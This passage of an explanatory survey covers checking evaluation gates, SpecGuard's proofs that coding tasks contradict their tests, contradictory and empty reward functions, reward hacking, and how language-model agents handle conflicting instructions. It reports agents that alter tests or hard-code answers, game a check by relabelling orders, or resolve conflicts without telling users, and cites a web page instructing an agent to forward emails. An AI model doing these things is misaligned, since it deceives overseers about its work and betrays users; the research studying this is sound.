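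After the gates were repaired, they accepted none of 209 damaged versions. Without further repairs, they wrongly accepted 23.3% of versions damaged by a new family of changes. The earlier rate was zero because the gates had been repaired against that same set of changes. A low error rate is therefore informative only if the gate is tested on kinds of damage that its author hasn't already used to improve it.

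Mechanical edits also can't produce every kind of defect. A requirement may concern how two files relate, such as a summary that must agree with its source, and random damage to one file rarely creates a plausible disagreement. For these cases, Bhardwaj and colleagues showed five AI models only the stated purpose of each task and had them write faulty work.

Neither method detects a gate that gets its result from the thing it is supposed to judge. Bhardwaj and colleagues report three such gates in their own system, all found in a pre-release audit by AI agents that hadn't written the code. One was supposed to test a platform's installation policy but consulted a stand-in for the platform. In these cases the work is present and the criterion may be strict, but the value being tested comes from the wrong source. Damaging the work doesn't reveal the fault, because the fault is in the code that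 reads the work. The fix is to have the gate read a value that the party being judged can't set.

Mutation testing also doesn't detect gates that are too strict. A gate that rejects everything catches every damaged version, so we must also check that the gate accepts some work known to be good.

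## Proving that a coding task contradicts its tests

A new coding task has no solution known to be correct, so nobody can check the tests by running them on one. If an agent keeps failing the tests, either its program is wrong or the tests reject every correct program.

*SpecGuard* (Biyani and Dvijotham, 2026) calls a task conflicted when no program can both follow its description and pass its tests. Agents given such tasks often alter the tests or hard-code the expected answers, so the SpecGuard tool checks for a conflict before an agent starts by trying to prove it in Lean. Biyani and Dvijotham also had a language model judge the same tasks directly, which makes their study the fullest comparison so far of formal checking and model judgement on realistic tasks.

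### The claim

A task consists of a description, such as a bug report, together with the existing code and the tests. SpecGuard formalizes the description and the tests separately and tries to establish

¬∃f (Spec(f) ∧ Test(f))

The symbol ∃ means "there exists", so the formula is true when no implementation f satisfies both formalizations. This is the same test for contradiction as before, applied to programs instead of runs.

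SpecGuard makes it easy to rule out every possible program by requiring an executable specification, a function that computes the right output for each input it covers. If this function returns one value and a test requires another, every program that agrees with the function fails that test, so a single mismatch rules out all programs. Lean can confirm the mismatch by calculation.

The drawback is that an executable specification has to choose one output even where the description allows several. *Spec-Test Coverage Gap* (Aggarwal and Hu, 2026) describes a bug report for Django, a framework for building websites, about a date field that crashes when somebody submits an enormous year. The test requires the exact result "0-0-0", which isn't in the report. A program can fix the crash and return "0-0-0", so the task isn't conflicted. But a specification that returned the submitted values unchanged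 would be just as reasonable, and it would fail the test. SpecGuard could then report a contradiction that doesn't exist, because its specification was stricter than the description.

### Three agents and a connector

A language model called the SpecAgent explores the code and writes the specification in Lean. It uses the code only as context, since the code still contains the bug. It can't see the tests, because it might copy an error from them into the specification, which would then agree with the tests and hide the conflict.

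The TestAgent translates each assertion (a single check within a test) into a record of the set-up, the inputs, the operation and the required result. Its instructions forbid it to repair or judge anything.

Because the agents work separately, their formalizations may represent the same situation differently. A third agent, the Certifier, writes a connector between the two formalizations. For each assertion, the connector builds the matching input, runs the specification on it and compares the output with the required result. If the specification can't express the situation, the connector has to return "none". The Certifier must build the input from the test's scenario, not from the required answer.

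A fixed program then assembles the files and uses Lean to try to prove that the connector covers every assertion and that at least one assertion fails. If Lean's kernel accepts the proof, SpecGuard has a certificate. Without a certificate, SpecGuard can still report a conflict if running the specification produced a mismatch. Otherwise it returns "no conflict" or "inconclusive".

The prompts forbid the agents from adding axioms, defining their own notation or using Lean's faster native evaluation. *Validating a Lean Proof*, in the Lean Language Reference, explains the danger of each. A theorem that uses an added axiom is only as sound as that axiom, custom notation can disguise what a theorem states, and native evaluation requires trusting the compiler as well as the kernel. To judge faithfulness, somebody still has to read the specification, the translated tests and the connector, all of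 which a model wrote.

### Year 1 as 001

In one task, a Django formatting code should print years with four digits, adding leading zeros where necessary. Biyani and Dvijotham changed a test to require 001 for year 1 instead of 0001.

The specification Claude Fable 5 wrote converts the year to text and pads it on the left with zeros to four characters. The formalized test requires year 1 to be formatted as "001". The connector runs the specification on 1, gets "0001", compares the two and returns "false". It checks a second assertion, about year 999, the same way. Lean then confirms that the connector covers both assertions and that they don't both pass, and reports that the proof uses no axioms.

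This certificate is short enough for a programmer to check against the bug report in a minute or two. Others are much longer. For a task about dates in web traffic, the specification was 192 lines long and could read three date formats. The altered test required the seconds value to be 38 for a time that ended in 37. The specification disagreed with this case and agreed with the six unaltered cases that were also formalized.

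### Five levels of evidence

Biyani and Dvijotham rank evidence of a conflict by how fully someone else can check it. The last column applies their levels to the task about years.

| Level | What supports the verdict | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Model judgement | A model's opinion | A model's verdict that 001 contradicts the bug report |
| Execution | A run of an executable specification | The specification prints 0001 where the test requires 001 |
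| Property testing | Many generated inputs | Hundreds of years, all checked for the leading zeros |
| Formal certificate | A theorem that the kernel has checked | Lean's proof that the specification fails the formalized test |
| Human verification | A certificate and a person's review | An engineer's confirmation that the Lean files match the report and the test |

They include property testing for completeness but didn't evaluate it.

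Certifying a conflict adds only a small step to finding it by execution, because the kernel checks the theorem by doing much the same calculation. The certificate removes the need to trust the program that ran the specification, but it doesn't make the specification more faithful to the task. On 95 altered problems from LiveCodeBench, a collection of short self-contained programming problems, SpecGuard detected 80 conflicts by execution and certified none. An engineer who wanted to act on those 80 verdicts would have to read the specifications even if the verdicts had been certified.

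### Results on 349 altered tasks

The main experiment used 349 tasks from SWE-bench, in which an agent must fix a real bug in an open-source Python project and hidden tests check the fix. Biyani and Dvijotham changed one expected result in each task's tests, in the style of *ImpossibleBench* (Zhong, Raghunathan and Carlini, 2025). They ran SpecGuard with each of four models, using the same model for all three agents, and measured false alarms on the unaltered tasks.

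The judge, GPT-5.6 Sol, had access to the code and the tests and could run commands. Its verdict was the majority of five attempts. In the table, "missed" means the judge wrongly answered "no conflict" on an altered task.

| System | Detected | Certified | Missed | Inconclusive | False alarms | Cost per task |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SpecGuard, GPT-5.6 Sol | 57.0% | 51.1% | 8.1% | 34.9% | 6.0% | $0.26 |
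| SpecGuard, Claude Opus 5 | 70.5% | 47.0% | 4.3% | 25.2% | 3.4% | $0.43 |
| SpecGuard, Claude Fable 5 | 72.8% | 49.6% | 6.6% | 20.6% | 4.0% | $0.70 |
| SpecGuard, Kimi K3 | 58.5% | 47.9% | 8.6% | 33.0% | 12.0% | $1.14 |
| Judge, GPT-5.6 Sol | 60.2% | none | 39.8% | 0.0% | 2.3% | $0.84 |

The abstract's two best figures, 72.8% detected and 51.1% certified, come from different models. The models' certification rates are so close that the differences could be due to chance. With the same model, the judge costs more than SpecGuard only because it votes five times, at about 17 cents a vote.

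Using Lean instead of Python added certificates and barely reduced detection when both methods had the same information. In the Python reference model, an agent writes the specification in Python, and the method reports a conflict when running that specification gives the wrong result. This method needs to know which assertion is in dispute, so Biyani and Dvijotham gave it both the original and the altered tests. It detected 74.8% of the conflicts. Given the same tests, SpecGuard detected 73.9% and certified 67.0%, and it cost a cent more per task.

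### What the lower miss rate is worth

Biyani and Dvijotham emphasise that SpecGuard misses 8.1% of the conflicts, while the judge misses 39.8%. But SpecGuard flags only 57.0% of the conflicts and the judge 60.2%, a difference well within the margin of error. The miss rates differ because the judge never returns "inconclusive", so every conflict it fails to flag counts as a miss, whereas most of those that SpecGuard fails to flag count as inconclusive. With this model, SpecGuard therefore gives false reassurance less often than the judge but doesn't find more conflicts.

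The judge's certainty comes partly from its instructions, which allowed "inconclusive" only when something concrete blocked the investigation, not as a middle verdict. Majority voting also hides doubt, because a three-to-two vote counts the same as a unanimous one. Treating split votes as inconclusive might have led the judge to miss fewer conflicts, though it would have left more tasks undecided.

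However, the judge gets credit for a correct verdict even if its reason is wrong, while SpecGuard has to predict the test results correctly. In *Can LLMs Detect Benchmark Defects?*, Park (2026) found that counting every flag as a detection overstated by up to 54 percentage points how often models identified the actual defect. A flag raised for the wrong reason still stops the agent, but it doesn't help anyone repair the task.

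The benefit of the lower miss rate depends on what the user does with inconclusive tasks. Real contradictions are rare. Dan, Da and colleagues (2026), in *SWE-Bench Pro V2*, reviewed all 731 public tasks of a harder successor to SWE-bench and found a contradiction between the instruction and the tests in 15 of them, about 2%. Suppose that 20 of 1,000 tasks are conflicted and that the rates for GPT-5.6 Sol apply. SpecGuard would then give a verdict of "conflict" or "inconclusive" to about 24% of the 980 sound tasks, or roughly 235.

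| Rule for holding a task back | Conflicted tasks held (of 20) | Sound tasks held (of 980) |
|---|---|---|
| The judge finds a conflict | 12 | 23 |
| SpecGuard finds a conflict | 11 | 59 |
| SpecGuard finds a conflict or is inconclusive | 18 | 235 |

A user who starts the agent unless the checker reports a conflict does better with the judge on both counts. SpecGuard's lower miss rate helps only a user who also holds back the inconclusive tasks. Compared with using the judge, this stops about six more conflicted tasks but also holds back about 210 more sound ones, or about 34 for each extra conflict. If reviewing a held-back task takes five minutes, this is worthwhile only if running the agent on a conflicted task would waste nearly three hours of someone's time on average. It might well do so if the agent can change a live database, but probably not if a person reviews all its changes anyway.

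The cautious rule is more useful when conflicts are common, for instance because an outsider may have tampered with the tests. If half the tasks contradicted their tests, the rule would stop fewer than one extra sound task for each extra conflict it caught.

A "no conflict" verdict from SpecGuard is also more reliable than one from the judge. In the example with 20 conflicted tasks, about 0.2% of the tasks that SpecGuard clears are conflicted, compared with 0.8% of those the judge clears.

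A different judge might improve on the 39.8% from SpecGuard's judge. Aggarwal and Hu had Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6.1 Sol look for tests that require details the description leaves open. The prompt made the models list everything the tests require and mark each item as stated, conventional or open, and a task counted only if both models flagged it. The pair caught 89% of the known cases and wrongly flagged 4% of the sound tasks. This is a different defect, and the cases were clear ones on which human reviewers had already agreed. But SpecGuard's judge had no such procedure to follow, so its result may not be the limit of what models can do by reading.

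### Where the errors arise

Over six runs, SpecGuard failed to detect the conflict in 793 of 2,094 attempts. In half of these failures, the connector covered only some of the assertions. In another 18% there was no connector, and in 19% SpecGuard gave a wrong verdict. Biyani and Dvijotham examined 99 of the wrong verdicts and traced 69% to the connector, 20% to a specification that was incorrect or too narrow, 8% to the translation of the tests, and none to Lean's proof checking.

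Matching two separately written formalizations is therefore harder than proving anything about them. The experiment with both versions of the tests supports this, since seeing which assertion had changed raised detection by 17 to 25 percentage points, depending on the model. Users usually don't have a correct version to compare with, but they do have two versions when somebody proposes an edit to an existing test, which is also when a new conflict is likely to enter a project.

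SpecGuard's results also depended on the kind of task. With GPT-5.6 Sol, it certified 63.4% of the conflicts that depended only on explicit inputs, such as the year. When a test relied on stored data or the state of the project's files, it certified 25.0% and gave a wrong verdict on 27.4%. It failed much more safely on tasks that needed a complicated algorithm, where 68.9% of results were inconclusive and 2.2% were wrong.

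In 51 of the 349 tasks, the altered assertion was unrelated to the description. One bug report concerned the dimensions of a matrix made by joining others, but the alteration changed a number in a matrix multiplication from 6 to 8. The specification covered only dimensions, so the connector returned "none" and the verdict was "inconclusive". Biyani and Dvijotham consider this the right answer because the description doesn't determine the result.

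Yet SpecGuard certified conflicts in 32.0% of attempts at these 51 tasks. The results count those attempts as successes, which contribute about 5 of the 51.1 percentage points. The contradictions in these tasks presumably depend on the existing code or on general knowledge, such as how to multiply matrices. The altered tests may well be wrong, but the certificates don't show that the tests contradict the description.

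### Why "no conflict" proves less

When the specification passes every formalized test, the two formalizations don't contradict each other, because the specification itself satisfies both. The original task may still contradict its tests, because the formalizations can omit the conflicting part. A real solution also has to work inside the project's code, which the specification only partly describes.

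Omissions do less harm to a verdict of "conflict" because they only weaken the specification. If the tests contradict the weaker specification, they also contradict the full description.

This helps to explain a much harsher result in *SWE-Proof* (Ma, Mikek and colleagues, 2026), where Claude Opus 4.8 wrote formal specifications for 500 SWE-bench tasks from the bug report and the code. Only 56% passed an audit by other models. The most common fault, in 42.5% of cases, was that the specification didn't cover all the behaviour the report required. That is a serious problem for proving a program correct, but less so for finding a contradiction. A specification that rejects correct behaviour would produce false contradictions, and the auditors found that fault in 13.1% of cases.

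### Certificates that prove too little

Biyani and Dvijotham had an annotator with Lean experience review 60 certificates for altered tasks, 15 from each model. The annotator rated 52 as faithful, 2 as weak and 6 as spurious. All 30 from the two Claude models were faithful, compared with 12 from GPT-5.6 Sol and 10 from Kimi K3. If 80% of all GPT-5.6 Sol's certificates were faithful, as in the sample, it would have faithful ones for about 41% of the tasks rather than 51.1%, though 15 certificates are too few for a precise estimate. The sample came only from tasks with a real conflict, so it doesn't show how convincing a certificate for a false alarm would look.

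One certificate is vacuous. The bug report said a chart should save normally, but the altered test required an error. The specification could not represent an error, so the connector returned "false" regardless of what the test required. The verdict was correct and the kernel accepted the proof, but the same proof would have worked for any requirement.

A variant of the test that replaces a theorem's conclusion would catch this. A checker could change the required result to whatever the specification returns and compile the certificate again. The certificate for year 1 would then fail, as it should, because "0001" equals "0001", but the chart's certificate would still compile.

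A certificate can also be correct but add almost no information. In another task, copying a variable was supposed to leave its data type unchanged, but the altered test required the copy to differ from the original. The specification just states that every field of the copy equals the same field of the original. The contradiction is real, but anyone who compared the task's requirement with the test's would see it just as quickly.

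### Conflicts that nobody planted

Biyani and Dvijotham also collected 22 conflicts that arose by accident in Python projects on GitHub during 2026. They searched for phrases such as "wrong assertion", checked each case by hand and didn't favor cases that were easy to formalize. SpecGuard with GPT-5.6 Sol reported a conflict in nine cases, eight of them with certificates. It returned "no conflict" in one case and was inconclusive in the other twelve.

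That is a detection rate of 41%, against 57.0% on the altered tasks, but with so few cases the gap could be due to chance. Biyani and Dvijotham wrote the task descriptions from what developers had said about the intended behaviour, so the descriptions may be clearer than an ordinary bug report. The search also found only conflicts that somebody had already reported. Because the set contains no sound tasks, it can't show how often false alarms would occur in everyday use.

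False alarms may matter more there than misses, since most faulty tasks aren't contradictory. Dan and colleagues found 141 tasks whose tests require something the instruction never states, more than nine times the number with contradictions. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* estimates that about 30% of the same 731 tasks are broken and lists instructions that contradict the tests as one of four main causes. When a task has an unstated requirement, a program can still satisfy both the description and the tests, so the right verdict is "no conflict" or "inconclusive". An executable specification is also most likely to raise a false alarm on these tasks, because it may produce a permissible output that differs from the one the tests expect.

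### Which side is wrong

SpecGuard assumes that the description is right and that the tests may be wrong, so it does not defend against an attacker who can edit the description. The description can also be wrong without an attacker. Dan and colleagues found 15 contradictions and repaired ten of them by correcting the instruction. They discarded the other five tasks because the tests were at fault.

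The certificate doesn't depend on this assumption. It shows that two formalizations can't both hold, whichever one is mistaken. But an agent that took the description as authoritative would have followed the wrong text in ten of those 15 tasks. A person who knows what the software is for and sees the sentence from the description beside the assertion that contradicts it can usually tell quickly which is wrong.

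## Contradictory and empty reward functions

Some agents receive a numerical objective instead of sentences. In reinforcement learning, where an agent learns by trial and error, a reward function gives a number for each action in each state of the environment. A policy is a rule for choosing an action in each state. Its value is the total reward it can expect:

V = E[r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …]

Here rₜ is the reward at step t, and γ is a discount factor between 0 and 1 that makes later rewards count for less. Training searches for a policy with the highest value.

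With finitely many states and actions, some policy always has the highest value, so a reward function can't contradict itself. The wishes that the designer wants it to express can still contradict each other. A reward function also can't be unachievable, because the agent's goal is to get as much reward as possible rather than a fixed amount, but a reward function can be empty.

### Cyclic preferences

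Suppose a user prefers trains to buses, buses to planes, and planes to trains. A utility function u, which gives each option a number, would have to satisfy

u(train) > u(bus) > u(plane) > u(train)

so u(train) would be greater than itself. Any two of the preferences are compatible, which makes the three a minimal core. Bowling, Martin and colleagues (2022), in *Settling the Reward Hypothesis*, accordingly require that a coherent goal contain no cycles.

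A group's preferences can form a cycle even when each member's preferences are sensible. Suppose three colleagues rank their travel options train > bus > plane, bus > plane > train, and plane > train > bus. Two of the three prefer trains to buses, two prefer buses to planes, and two prefer planes to trains. Rewards are commonly learned from such votes by choosing the scores that make the votes most probable. In this case, all three options get the same score, so the contradictory preferences produce an empty reward without any warning.

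### Sound wishes that no reward expresses

Some tasks are consistent but can't be expressed by the standard kind of reward function, a Markov reward, which depends only on the current step and not on what happened before. In *On the Expressivity of Markov Reward*, Abel, Dabney and colleagues (2021) consider three ways to state a task: a set of acceptable policies, a ranking of policies, and a ranking of trajectories (sequences of states and actions). Either ranking may leave some pairs uncompared. For each of the three ways, Abel and colleagues prove that some tasks have no Markov reward.

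A reward function can always express a single desired policy if that policy picks one definite action in each state. *Utility Theory for Sequential Decision Making* (2022) gives the construction, a reward of +1 for the action the policy would take and −1 for any other. When several policies are acceptable, a reward function may not be able to express them.

For example, a user may accept British or American spelling as long as the agent sticks to one. In the smallest version of this task, an agent moves back and forth between a left and a right state, starting on the left, and chooses action 1 or 2 each time. It should take the same action in both states, but either will do. Let xᵢ be the reward for action i on the left and yⱼ the reward for action j on the right. The policy that takes i on the left and j on the right has the value

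Vᵢⱼ = (xᵢ + γyⱼ) / (1 − γ²)

It follows that

V₁₁ + V₂₂ = V₁₂ + V₂₁

The two consistent policies have the same total value as the two mixed policies. If both consistent policies have the highest possible value M, the values of the mixed policies add up to 2M. Neither can exceed M, so both equal M and the mixed policies are optimal too. Even if the consistent policies differ in value, they can't each beat both mixed policies, because their total would then be larger.

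Abel and colleagues use the opposite version of this task, in which the two actions must differ. They also mention a robot on a grid that can pick any direction but should always move in the one it picks.

The user's wish, G(british) ∨ G(american) in LTL, isn't contradictory, because an agent can satisfy it by picking one spelling at the start and keeping to it. A task for which no reward exists is therefore not necessarily contradictory, and the designer may only need another way to state it.

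In another of their examples, the task requires a particular action in a state that the agent never reaches. A policy that complies behaves identically to one that differs only in that state, so no reward can favour the first over the second, and that part of the task has no effect.

### Building a reward or reporting that none exists

Abel and colleagues also give algorithms that find a suitable reward function or report that none exists. The algorithms use the fact that a policy's value is a sum of the rewards weighted by its visit counts, the expected number of times it takes each action in each state, with later visits discounted. If the environment is known, a program can compute these counts and write the task as linear inequalities with the rewards as unknowns. Linear programming solves these inequalities in polynomial time.

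Given a set of acceptable policies, the program searches for rewards that give them all the same value, and a higher value than every neighbouring unacceptable policy by a margin ε. A neighbouring policy differs from an acceptable one in exactly one state. The program makes ε as large as possible. If the largest ε is positive, the program returns the rewards. Otherwise, it reports that no such rewards exist.

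Checking the neighbours is enough. Any unacceptable policy can be improved one state at a time until it is optimal, and the last policy before it becomes acceptable is a neighbour. That neighbour is at least as good as the original policy, so every acceptable policy, having beaten the neighbour, also beats the original. With 20 states and three actions there are about 3.5 billion policies, but each has only 40 neighbours.

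In the spelling task, the linear program requires V₁₁ ≥ V₁₂ + ε and V₂₂ ≥ V₂₁ + ε. Adding these and using the equation above gives 0 ≥ 2ε, so no positive margin exists. Whenever a linear program has no solution, some weighted sum of its constraints produces a contradiction like this, and the weights can serve as an easily checked proof that no solution exists.

Abel and colleagues ran the algorithm on random sets of acceptable policies, mostly in environments with four states and three actions. In nearly all settings, some sets had no reward function that expressed them, and the share of such sets grew as the acceptable policies became less alike. People don't choose tasks at random, so this doesn't show how often real tasks lack a reward function. The algorithms are fast only if rewards can be any number. Finding a reward function is NP-hard if rewards must come from a fixed list, such as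 0 and 1.

### Several goals, and caution

In *On the Limitations of Markovian Rewards*, Skalse and Abate (2024) set a stricter standard. They require the reward to rank all policies correctly, because training often stops at a policy that isn't optimal. They prove that a task with several goals has a Markov reward only if a weighted sum of the goals gives the right ranking.

A weighted sum of each customer's service cannot rank plans by their worst-off customer. Suppose plan A gives two customers 10 and 0 points of service, plan B gives them 0 and 10, and plan C gives them 4 each. C should rank highest because its worst-off customer gets 4 points instead of 0. With weights w₁ and w₂, A and B score 5(w₁ + w₂) on average, and C scores 4(w₁ + w₂). C can outscore both only if w₁ + w₂ is negative, but then serving nobody, which scores 0, would wrongly rank above C.

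Risk aversion causes a similar problem. A user may prefer a guaranteed 5 points to a 50% chance of 11, although the gamble is worth 5.5 on average. Economists model this by applying a function such as the logarithm to the total, so that each extra point counts for less. Skalse and Abate prove that, at least when γ is 0.5 or more, no Markov reward can have a total equal to such a function of another Markov reward's total, because if two Markov rewards rank all conceivable trajectories the same way, their totals differ only by a positive factor and a constant.

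A cautious choice depends on what the agent already has. Bowling and colleagues describe an agent that first receives 0 or 1 by chance and then chooses between 0 and 1. A user who mainly wants a predictable total would have it choose the opposite of what it received, so that the total is always 1. To do this, the agent has to remember the first number.

### More memory or more rewards

Many of these tasks can be given a reward function once the state includes more of the past. In the spelling task, recording the last action and giving 1 point for repeating it is enough. With γ = 0.9, both consistent policies are then worth 9 and both mixed ones 0. *Reinforcement Learning with Stochastic Reward Machines* (2025) describes a general version of this approach, in which a small automaton tracks the history the reward depends on. Such an automaton has a fixed number of states, so it can't count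 without limit. *Expressive Reward Synthesis with the Runtime Monitoring Language* (Donnelly, Ferrando and Belardinelli, 2025) replaces it with a richer language that can.

Bowling and colleagues identify exactly which preferences a Markov reward can express if the discount may vary from step to step. The preferences must meet five conditions. Four come from John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern's utility theory, including one that rules out cycles. The fifth is that adding the same step before two possible futures may weaken the preference between them but never reverse it. The spelling task breaks this condition because the user prefers a British spelling after a British one but an American spelling after an American one. If the reward may depend on the entire history, the first four conditions are enough.

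Those four still exclude more than contradictions. One requires every pair of outcomes to be ranked or judged equally good. *Three Dogmas of Reinforcement Learning* (2024) points out that a reward therefore can't represent aims that a person considers incomparable. Someone who declines to rank justice against mercy isn't inconsistent, but any reward function will rank them or give them equal value.

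Another remedy is to use several rewards with a threshold for each. Miura (2023) does this for the task in which the two actions must differ, in *On the Expressivity of Multidimensional Markov Reward*. One reward adds a point for each use of action 2, and the other subtracts a point. The first total must be at least 2 and the second at least −8, which means the first can be at most 8. With γ = 0.9, the first total is 0 if the agent never uses action 2, 4.7 or 5.3 if it uses it in one state, and 10 if it uses it in both, so only the acceptable policies meet both thresholds. Miura proves that thresholds like these can single out any set of deterministic policies, provided that no acceptable policy has the same visit counts as an unacceptable one.

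### Rewards that are empty

Abel and Ho (2026), in *The syntax and semantics of goals*, compare the numbers in a reward function to the words of a sentence, and the preference those numbers express to the sentence's meaning. Different numbers can express the same preference, and some express no preference.

The simplest empty reward is a constant. A reward of 1 at every step, with γ = 0.9, gives every policy a value of 10. A reward that is always 0 satisfies every requirement that one policy be "at least as good" as another, so Abel and colleagues' algorithm includes a margin ε to exclude it.

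Other empty rewards look informative. Designers often add extra rewards, called shaping, to guide an agent towards a distant goal. This can go wrong, as in a case from 1998 that Klassen (2016), in *Policy invariance under reward transformations*, quotes. Researchers rewarded a simulated cyclist for riding towards the goal but didn't penalise it for riding away, and it learned to ride in circles. Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, found a form of shaping that avoids this. The designer gives each state s a number Φ(s), its potential, and the agent receives

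F = γΦ(next state) − Φ(current state)

Suppose this term is the whole reward. A delivery robot starts at a depot with potential 2 and can drive to a customer's door with potential 10. With γ = 0.9, driving to the door gives a reward of 0.9 × 10 − 2 = 7, and staying at the depot gives 0.9 × 2 − 2 = −0.2. The total discounted reward is the same whatever the robot does, even though driving to the door gives a higher immediate reward.

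| Policy | Rewards | Value |
|---|---|---|
| Stay at the depot | −0.2 at every step | −2 |
| Drive to the door and stay | 7, then −1 at every step | −2 |
| Keep driving back and forth | 7 and −8.2 in turn | −2 |

When the rewards along any route are added up, the potentials cancel because each is added once and subtracted once, leaving only −Φ(start), here −2. Adding this term to a useful reward therefore shifts the value of every policy by the same amount and leaves the policies' ranking unchanged, though it can speed up learning. Ng and colleagues also prove that any other kind of added term can change which policy is best in some environment.

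A program can test whether a reward is empty by computing the highest and lowest values that any policy can get. If they are equal, the reward is empty. Checking only whether the listed rewards are all the same would miss the delivery robot's empty reward.

### When optimising a substitute is safe

Designers usually train an agent on a proxy, a reward that stands in for what they really want. In *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022) call a proxy hackable if it and the true reward rank some pair of policies in opposite orders. They call a reward trivial if it gives all policies the same value, as the empty rewards just described do.

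The paper's main theorem applies to any set of policies that contains some policy and all those with slightly different action probabilities. On such a set, an unhackable proxy must rank all the policies exactly as the true reward does, unless one of the two rewards is empty.

The exception for trivial rewards is necessary because a constant proxy never ranks one policy above another, so it passes the safety test by never ranking a pair wrongly. A designer who checked only for wrong rankings could approve a proxy from which the agent learns nothing.

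The argument is simplest if the agent can flip a coin at the start to choose between two policies. If a proxy is unhackable, some policy is best by both rewards and another is worst by both. Suppose each reward is scaled from 0 for the worst policy to 100 for the best, and some policy scores 60 on the true reward and 40 on the proxy. Flipping a fair coin between the best and worst policies averages 50 on both, so the policy beats the coin flip on the true reward but loses to it on the proxy. To avoid such reversals, every policy must score the same on both scales.

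A cleaning robot example shows how randomness can make a proxy hackable. Each of three rooms is worth 1 point, but the proxy counts only the attic and the bedroom. If the robot either cleans a room or doesn't, this proxy is unhackable, meaning that a higher proxy score never comes with a lower true score. But if one robot cleans the attic half the time and another always cleans the kitchen, the first scores higher on the proxy (0.5 versus 0) and lower on the true reward (0.5 versus 1).

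Skalse and colleagues give a proof that, for any finite set of policies, there is always a non-trivial, unhackable proxy that isn't a perfect substitute. *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* (2026) adds the missing condition that the policies' visit counts must not all lie on one line. With only two policies, for instance, the condition fails, and a non-trivial proxy can only agree with the true ranking or reverse it.

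A hackable proxy needn't cause harm in practice, because the definition counts every reversal, including those involving policies that training would never find. Skalse and colleagues note that a robot learning to wash dishes is very unlikely to solve climate change along the way, so it hardly matters that its reward function would give no credit for doing so.

### What a deployed agent lacks

Except for the search for cycles, these tests need a model of the environment that gives the probability of each action's possible outcomes. Abel and colleagues prove that a task can have a suitable reward in each of two environments but no single reward that works in both. Skalse and Abate give the example "you should always be able to return to the start state". A reward can express this in any given environment, but the designer first has to work out which states the agent can return from. No single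 reward expresses it in all environments.

An inaccurate world model can also undermine a correct reward. *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* proves that, if an agent's policy may change over time, a wrong model reverses the order of some pair of policies. The only exceptions are when the wrong model ranks all policies correctly, or when either the wrong model or the true one ranks them all as equal.

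The tests also need an exact statement of the task, such as a list of acceptable policies or the true reward. An agent that books travel has only a few paragraphs from the user, without such a statement or a list of everything that airlines' websites might do. It can still look for cycles in the user's preferences, because that requires only the preferences themselves. If the user has asked for trains over buses, buses over planes and planes over trains at different points in a long conversation, the agent can find the cycle and ask which preference to drop.

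## What agents do when they are given a contradiction

Once an agent has found two instructions that exclude each other, it still has to do something. Suppose a customer orders an item that the shop doesn't have, and the shop's agent has been working under both backorder rules. It has four options:

- Report the conflict and ask which rule to follow.
- Report the conflict, choose a rule and carry on.
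- Choose a rule and say nothing.
- Satisfy the letter of a check but not its purpose. If a script counts the orders marked "backorder", the agent can postpone the order under another name, which passes the check and breaks the ban.

If an agent asks the user how to resolve a contradiction, it leaves the decision to them but delays the work. If it makes a choice and tells the user, the work continues and the user can still reverse the choice. If it doesn't tell them, they don't know there is anything to reverse. If it games a check to make it pass, the result also misleads them into thinking the work is sound.

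### How often agents mention the conflict

He et al. gave six models ConInstruct instructions with one to six conflicts each and sorted the 3,600 responses by how the model handled the conflicts. With one or two conflicts, GPT-4o answered without mentioning them in 97.5% of cases. Claude Sonnet 4.5 did best but told the user about them in only 45%, asking for clarification in 36% and announcing its own choice in 9%. It missed very few conflicts when asked to look for them, so it could probably have recognised most of those it didn't mention.

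The Claude models flagged a problem more often when an instruction contained more conflicts. Claude 3.5 Sonnet did so in 32% of cases with one or two conflicts and 64% of cases with five or six. When asked, Qwen2.5-32B identified nearly every instruction with more than two conflicts as defective, but it usually carried out the instruction anyway.

When agents resolve a contradiction without saying so, they often favour one side. Lee and colleagues gave models two opposed roles at once. Of the answers, 45% followed only one role, 30% were compromises, 23% answered separately for each role and 2% were refusals. The model that judged the answers rated 35% of the compromises as leaning towards one role. When the roles were a buyer and a seller, 62% of the compromises leaned towards the buyer.

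Agents that act through tools may say even less about contradictions. *Navigating Epistemic Parity in LLM Agents* (2026) examines conflicts between a user's saved preference and a "skill", a stored procedure for a certain kind of task. The models mentioned the conflict in 5.1% of 1,383 runs, stopped to ask in 5.9% and disclosed nothing in 89.0%. In 887 runs the model settled the conflict by calling a tool, and in 876 of these the call was its entire output. The output format may explain some of the missing warnings, because an agent that writes only tool calls has nowhere to put one.

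For WhoWins, the largest study of such conflicts, Laddha, Pradhan and Srivastava (2026, *Position, Role or Label?*) collected 1,887,356 replies from 14 models with downloadable weights. Each of their 1,080 scenarios has up to five instructions that no reply can satisfy together. In one scenario, instructions from five sources each require a different style of capitalization and separators in data field names. A program determines which instruction a reply followed, so the results don't depend on a model's judgement.

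When two instructions conflicted, at most 2.92% of the replies flagged the conflict or hedged. Laddha and colleagues counted these replies by searching for typical phrases, which could miss unusual wording. They also counted only replies that followed one of the instructions, so the result shows that these models rarely say they have made a choice, but not how often they ask before choosing.

### Which instruction wins

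In WhoWins, the order of two conflicting instructions strongly affected which one models followed. When both were in the same message, models followed the first in 72% to 95% of the replies that followed either, depending on the model and whether it reasoned before answering. When they were in separate messages, models followed the first in 23% to 63% of such replies.

He et al. found the opposite effect within a single message, where a requirement was more likely to be met if it came later. They used different models and longer instructions, with requirements for content, keywords and phrases, whereas the WhoWins lines are short and set a single property. Either difference could explain the disagreement. Users therefore can't rely on a rule like "the last instruction wins", and moving a sentence may change what the agent does without anyone noticing.

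### Ranking the sources

Developers try to make agents handle contradictions predictably with an instruction hierarchy, which ranks the sources of instructions by how much the model should trust them. Usually the system message, written by whoever deploys the model, outranks the user's messages, which outrank text that tools return. If an agent opens a web page containing an instruction to forward the user's emails, it should ignore the instruction because text returned by tools ranks lowest. OpenAI's published rules for its models distinguish five levels of authority.

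Ranking sources settles conflicts between sources but not within one. If the shop's owner writes both backorder rules in the same message, the rules have equal rank. *Many-Tier Instruction Hierarchy in LLM Agents* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2026) proposes a finer ranking that gives each instruction its own priority number, even within a message. But someone has to assign the numbers, and the paper's prompt still needs a rule that the later instruction wins a tie. That rule always produces an answer, but the order in which the owner typed the backorder rules may have nothing to do with which matters more.

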